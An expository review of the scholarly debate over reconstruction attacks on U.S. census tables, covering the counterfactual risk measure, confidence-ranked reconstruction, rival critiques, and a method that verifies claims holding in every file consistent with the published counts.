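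Even so, this is reidentification by Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's own definition, because each person is unique in the characteristics used for linking and the team checked the identities against the census. The result contradicts their statement that rebuilding unidentified records poses no real disclosure threat in itself, at least where an attacker also has a good list of names. It gives much less support to the figures the Bureau first used to make its case, because an attacker could have used the largest group on each block to guess the race of most of the 179 million people the Bureau counted as reidentified.

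Other people were at some risk too. Abowd and colleagues report that about 23.8 million people lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from the largest group there. Inferences about them from the reconstructed records were correct more than half the time and were at least 32.6 percentage points more accurate than proportional guessing.

### What if the person had been left out?

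Jarmin and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a general standard in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2023. They use a medical analogy to compare three ways to measure the risk from a publication. Absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within a given number of months. A before-and-after comparison is like measuring how that chance changes after treatment. A counterfactual comparison is like a clinical trial, which compares treated patients with similar untreated patients.

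For a published table, the counterfactual test compares two probabilities:

P(the person's answer is S | the publication, with their record included)

P(the person's answer is S | the publication, with their record left out)

In both cases the attacker also has any outside information they started with. If the probabilities are close, the person would have gained little privacy by staying out of the census. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. Abowd and colleagues could not run the test exactly, because they would have had to remove each person in turn and swap, tabulate and reconstruct the data again each time. As a practical substitute, they used guesses based on the block's makeup.

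The measures give different risks for the ten identical White men. V. Joseph Hotz and colleagues, who had called for a moratorium on differential privacy, define absolute risk as the probability that an attacker both finds a person's record and learns the confidential fact. That probability is one in ten for each man, but it is one if the attacker only has to learn the fact. The risk is close to zero under the counterfactual test, because the other nine men's records would have revealed his race without his own. All of these measures show a high risk for the Asian woman on the White block, unless swapping has moved her record.

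Jarmin and colleagues prefer the counterfactual test because it does not count inferences from general knowledge as breaches of confidentiality. They cite a large study, begun in the 1950s, that established the link between smoking and cancer. A smoker who took no part in it might still have had to pay more for insurance afterward, which is a harm but not a breach of confidentiality. They also list about a dozen properties that a good measure should have. They conclude that no measure can have them all, but that the counterfactual test has the most and absolute risk has the fewest.

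Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues (2024), including Domingo-Ferrer and David Sánchez, rejected this test in a letter to the journal, *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al. is not a measure of disclosure risk*. The cancer example shows that the test can indeed miss a disclosure. If any one of the ten men is left out, an attacker who sees that the other nine all have cancer will strongly suspect that he has it too. Each man's own record adds little, so the test assigns each of them little risk. Yet all ten answered under a promise of confidentiality, and anyone can now learn their diagnosis. Jarmin and colleagues catch this case only through a separate item on their list, which treats any nearly perfect inference about a person as a high risk.

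Two other letters appeared with it in March 2024. Hotz and colleagues defended the role of absolute risk. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, objected to the sharp line between statistical inference and reconstruction. They argued that reconstruction, which uses the constraints in the published tables, is also inference, and that combining it with the common method of predicting a person's race from their surname and neighborhood would predict people's answers better than either method alone. They added that the experiment the Bureau used to justify the new system did not measure disclosure as Jarmin and colleagues now define it. This is correct for the 17% and the 58%, which the Bureau presented without estimating what an attacker could have guessed anyway. Abowd and colleagues added that comparison later.

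Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2024) answered all three letters in a single paragraph, *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al.* They thanked the writers for their passion and said feedback from outside scholars had improved the 2020 system, but they did not respond to any of the objections.

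## Does ranking reconstructed records by confidence expose people?

An attacker who rebuilds a census file from published tables usually can't tell which of its records are right. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this problem in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, with an attack that ranks the rebuilt records by how likely they are to be real. Damien Desfontaines, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, considers the paper a compelling answer to the objection that attackers can't know whether their records are accurate. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* describes the published statistics as "a lock that can be picked". Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and three colleagues reran the attack and concluded that it threatens nobody's privacy.

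### How the attack works

The attacker has a list of published counts, Q(D), for an area whose true records, D, are confidential. A program called RAP (relaxed adaptive projection), which was first a tool for making synthetic data, searches for an artificial file D′ whose own counts come as close as possible to the published ones. It tries to minimize

‖Q(D′) − Q(D)‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

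A record can't change gradually from male to female, so RAP temporarily allows values in between. It improves the file in many small steps, then randomly rounds each record to a permitted combination of values. The steps also involve chance, and the starting file can be random, so each run produces a different file. Dick and colleagues run the program many times, pool the files and rank record prototypes by how often they appear, with the most frequent first. A prototype is one combination of values for attributes such as block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, however many people share it.

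The idea is that if the tables force a record to exist, nearly every run should find it, and if they leave a choice, the runs should disagree. It is tempting to conclude that a record found in 90 of 100 runs has a 90% chance of being real. Dick and colleagues explain when this would be correct. Suppose every possible file has some probability before anyone sees the tables. The tables rule out many files and leave a distribution over the rest. If each run drew a file from that distribution, the true file and the rebuilt one would be two draws from the same source, and

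E[χ(D, D′)] = E[χ(D̃, D′)],

where D̃ and D′ come from separate runs, and χ is 1 if both files contain a given record and 0 otherwise. An attacker could then learn how often a run agrees with the truth by checking how often two runs agree with each other.

Dick and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in general and have no formal evidence that RAP satisfies it. A record might recur only because the program tends to converge on it.

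The ranking algorithm also counts every copy of a record, whereas the argument concerns only whether the record is present at all. Over 100 runs, a prototype that ten people share, and that appears ten times in each file, scores 1,000. One person's unique record scores 100 if every run finds it once. A false prototype that appears three times in half the runs scores 150, so it ranks above the unique record. If the attacker counted runs instead of copies, the unique record would score 100 and the false prototype 50.

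### What the tests found

The real 2010 records are confidential, so Dick and colleagues used a file of 312 million artificial records that the Bureau had released while developing its 2020 system. They treated this file as the truth, calculated from it the same kinds of tables the Bureau had used in its own attack, and tried to recover the records from the tables. They attacked one randomly chosen tract and six blocks in each state, using an ordinary desktop computer. The tests put no real person's record at risk, and they could not measure how much swapping had protected the real tables.

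Dick and colleagues scored the attack by its match rate, the share of the top k prototypes that appear at least once in the target file. A high match rate may mean little in an area where most people are alike, as the simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper was meant to show. Dick and colleagues therefore compared the attack with guesses based on how common each prototype was in the surrounding tract, county or state, or nationwide. For the strongest comparison, they split an area's records randomly in half and used one half to guess the other.

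When it started from random files, the attack beat every guess except the one based on half of the area's own records. In tracts, with the block left out of each record, the attack could list half as many prototypes as existed, with more than 90% of them correct. When the team started the attack from the held-out half of the records, it also beat the guess based on half of the area's records.

The last result shows that the tables add information even for someone who already knows a great deal, but it is a poor guide to what a realistic attacker could do, because no ordinary outsider has half the records for a block. The results on blocks from a random start are more useful because the attack beat guesses based on the surrounding tract. They are better evidence than the Bureau's original 17% and 58% figures that the tables reveal particular records and not just the general makeup of an area.

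The exact match rates are less reliable. In the artificial file, unusually many prototypes occur exactly five times in their block or tract, and some blocks of 20 people contain only four kinds of person. Dick and colleagues therefore emphasize the comparisons over the absolute rates.

They also tested the method on state-level extracts from the American Community Survey, which had 16 to 21 characteristics per person. They ran the attack using counts for every combination of values of any two characteristics, then of any three. Match rates stayed well above 80% throughout the ranking and were much higher with three characteristics than with two. They calculated these counts themselves, so the test did not attack the tables the Bureau publishes from the survey.

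Dick and colleagues conclude that the only defense is to make the published figures less precise, as differential privacy does. Replacing the tables with synthetic microdata that reproduce them exactly would not help, because an attacker could recalculate the tables. But their survey results suggest that publishing less is another defense. The attack did worse without the three-way counts, although it still did well.

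They also acknowledge that the ranking doesn't show how many people share a prototype, that attaching names to records is a separate problem, and that the attacker gets no calibrated probabilities. Without those probabilities, an attacker would know which records to check first but not how far down the list to trust them.

Within a month, Sallie Ann Keller, the Bureau's chief scientist, and Abowd, her predecessor, endorsed the work in a commentary in the same journal, *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*. They called the ranking "a guided map for an attacker to follow" and argued that an attacker can do harm without rebuilding a whole database. Keller and Abowd compared reconstruction to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible organization fixes before anyone exploits it. They also wanted agencies to take the threat seriously for surveys that cover only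 a sample of the population. They did not mention that the ranking is uncalibrated.

### Ten people with the same record

Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar objected in a letter to the journal that the attack does not account for multiplicity, the number of people who share a prototype. If ten people share one, an attacker cannot tell whose record is whose. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) responded in *Reply to Sanchéz et al.: Multiplicity does not protect privacy*. They imagined two married 46-year-old men in the American Community Survey, with the same race and level of education. If the two also match on everything else, an attacker who learns their shared prototype learns the citizenship and income of both.

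Suppose ten 30-year-old women on a block share a prototype that gives their race as Asian and their ethnicity as not Hispanic. An attacker knows one woman's name, address, sex and age, and wants to know her race. If these ten are the only 30-year-old women on the block, the prototype reveals the race of all ten. If twenty White women of the same age also live there, the chance that she is Asian is one in three. The ranking lists each prototype only once, so it would not show the attacker that the groups differ in size. The attacker could estimate the sizes from the raw counts behind the ranking or from the block's published tables of sex and age band for each race.

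Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction*, a longer study that they revised in September 2024, set out what such an inference requires:

- Nobody else in the data may share the person's known characteristics but have a different confidential one.
- The data must cover the whole population, or the attacker cannot be sure that the person is in them. The census meets this condition, but the American Community Survey does not.
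- The attack must not produce other prototypes that fit what is known about the person but give different confidential values.

The first two conditions hold in the example of the two men because it is assumed that the attacker knows they are in the survey and that their records are identical. Most readers of a sample survey would not know that. But the reply is right about multiplicity. Sharing a record with others protects a person from reidentification, but it protects against attribute disclosure only if the confidential answers vary. Sánchez and colleagues themselves cite research showing that such variety prevents attribute disclosure.

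However, the reply does not fit easily with the case for differential privacy. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent an inference about one of the ten women if the other nine women's records would support the same inference.

### Running the attack again

Sánchez and colleagues used the original code, data and settings. They attacked the same kinds of sample (50 tracts and 300 blocks) and made 100 reconstructions of each. They then checked how many people shared each prototype.

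The top-ranked prototypes were mostly the common ones. The correlation between a prototype's ranking and its multiplicity ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, depending on the test, as one would expect from an algorithm that counts copies. Only 10.17% of the records in the block data and 1.85% in the tract data were unique, and Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the ranking fails to pick out the people most at risk. This seriously weakens the claim that the top of the list would guide an identity thief, because the records there are generally the hardest to connect to one person.

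The figures for unique records are probably far too low for the country as a whole, though. Dick and colleagues chose the blocks by size, not at random. For each state, they took the largest block, one close to the average size, and those closest to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the largest. People on big blocks are more likely to share a prototype, and so are people in an artificial file with too many groups of exactly five. In the real 2010 census, 44% of people were the only ones of their sex and age on their block. They remain unique when race and ethnicity are added, so the real share of unique records was at least four times the 10.17% in the block data.

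Sánchez and colleagues also counted the false prototypes, which appeared in at least one reconstruction but not in the target file, and the real prototypes that were missing from every reconstruction.

| Area attacked | Starting file | False prototypes for each real one | Real prototypes never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts | Random | 48.1 | 8.16% |
| Tracts | Held-out half of the records | 22.2 | 3.07% |
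| Blocks | Random | 8.2 | 3.31% |
| Blocks | Held-out half of the records | 4.5 | 1.01% |

They argue that with so many false prototypes, an attacker could not draw any reliable conclusion about a person. But the count pools all 100 runs, so a prototype that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared every time. If a block has 40 real prototypes, and each run finds 36 of them and adds four false ones that never recur, 100 runs produce 400 false prototypes, ten for each real one. The average real prototype appears in 90 runs and each false one in only one, so the ranking separates them easily. More runs would add more false prototypes without making the top of the list any worse.

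In the actual results, match rates were lower further down the ranking, where the false prototypes do matter. A person with a rare record may appear there among dozens of invented people, and an attacker would have little reason to choose the right one. The number of false prototypes is therefore a good argument against using the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't contradict what Dick and colleagues found at the top.

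For the same reason, the third condition for attribute disclosure is too strict. An attacker who finds two prototypes that fit a neighbor, one from 95 runs and the other from two, can prefer the first. Sánchez and colleagues did not directly test whether that choice would usually be right. They inferred from the number of false prototypes that attribute disclosure would fail. A direct test would take each person's block, sex and age, find the highest-ranked prototype that fits, and compare its race and ethnicity with the true values and with a guess from the block's makeup. Dick and colleagues did not run this test either.

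Sánchez and colleagues add that such an elaborate attack is unnecessary. The 2010 tables for the first tract in Autauga County, Alabama, show nine White boys under one, seven of them not Hispanic, so the other two must be Hispanic. By repeating this subtraction for every age, sex and race, anyone can list everybody in the tract. The list doesn't show which block people live on, and it combines everyone of more than one race into a single group, whereas Dick and colleagues distinguished 63 combinations. Still, the argument seems at odds with *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy*, which two of the researchers had just published. They again respond that the list reproduces only the swapped file.

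### Claims that are true of every possible file

Subtraction has an advantage over ranking because its results are certain. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such results when the tables are too sparse to determine a whole file. Two of them, Terrance Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu, had also worked on the ranked attack.

Their method produces claims of the form "exactly m households on this block fit description a". The description can leave some characteristics open. A claim counts as verified if

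Count(a, D′) = m for every file D′ such that Q(D′) = Q(D).

The attacker first uses optimization software to generate up to 100 files that reproduce the published counts exactly, and keeps only the claims that are true in all of them. For each claim, the attacker then uses the software to search for a file that fits the tables but makes the claim false. If no such file exists, the claim must be true of the original file from which the tables were made.

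Liu and colleagues tested this on household records from the Bureau's artificial data. Each record had ten characteristics, including the household's size and type, whether the home was owned or rented, and the householder's age and race. The team chose 500 small blocks, ten from each state, and used 621 counts for each block. For every block, at least two different sets of records fitted the counts, so an attacker could not have been certain of rebuilding any block completely.

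Many claims about single households were still certain. For example, on one block in Baldwin County, Alabama, exactly one household consisted of a White Hispanic woman between 65 and 75 who lived alone and owned her home without a mortgage. She is artificial, like everyone else in the file. The table shows how many households the method singled out across all 500 blocks.

| Characteristics in the claim | Households singled out, of 4,930 | Share |
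|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,328 | 27% |
| 7 | 908 | 18% |
| 8 | 484 | 10% |
| 9 | 168 | 3% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.3% |

These claims would have been hard to guess. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that each would be true of a random group of households from the same tract or state. For most kinds of claim, the median probability was below 2%, and no claim had a probability above 50%.

The method depends heavily on small counts. On the blocks of ten households, claims with six characteristics singled out 669 households. When the team removed every count of one from the tables, the number fell to 249. Removing the zeros as well left less than 6% of the counts, but the claims still singled out 47 households. Suppressing small counts would therefore greatly reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

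Muralidhar's objection that many different files fit the same tables doesn't apply to the claims the method verifies, because those claims hold in every such file. The attacker doesn't have to know which file is the true one or decide how much confidence to place in a high ranking. But if the agency swapped households before making the tables, the woman in the claim may live on another block.

The claims also contain no names. A neighbor who knows that a woman of about 70 lives alone on the Baldwin County block can be sure that she has no mortgage only if no other woman of about that age lives alone there. The neighbor could check this with the same method, by verifying a second claim that exactly one household fits the description when the mortgage is left out. If both claims hold and swapping has not moved her, the neighbor has learned a confidential fact about her without guessing. Liu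 and colleagues counted the households they could single out, but not how many of those a neighbor could recognize this way.
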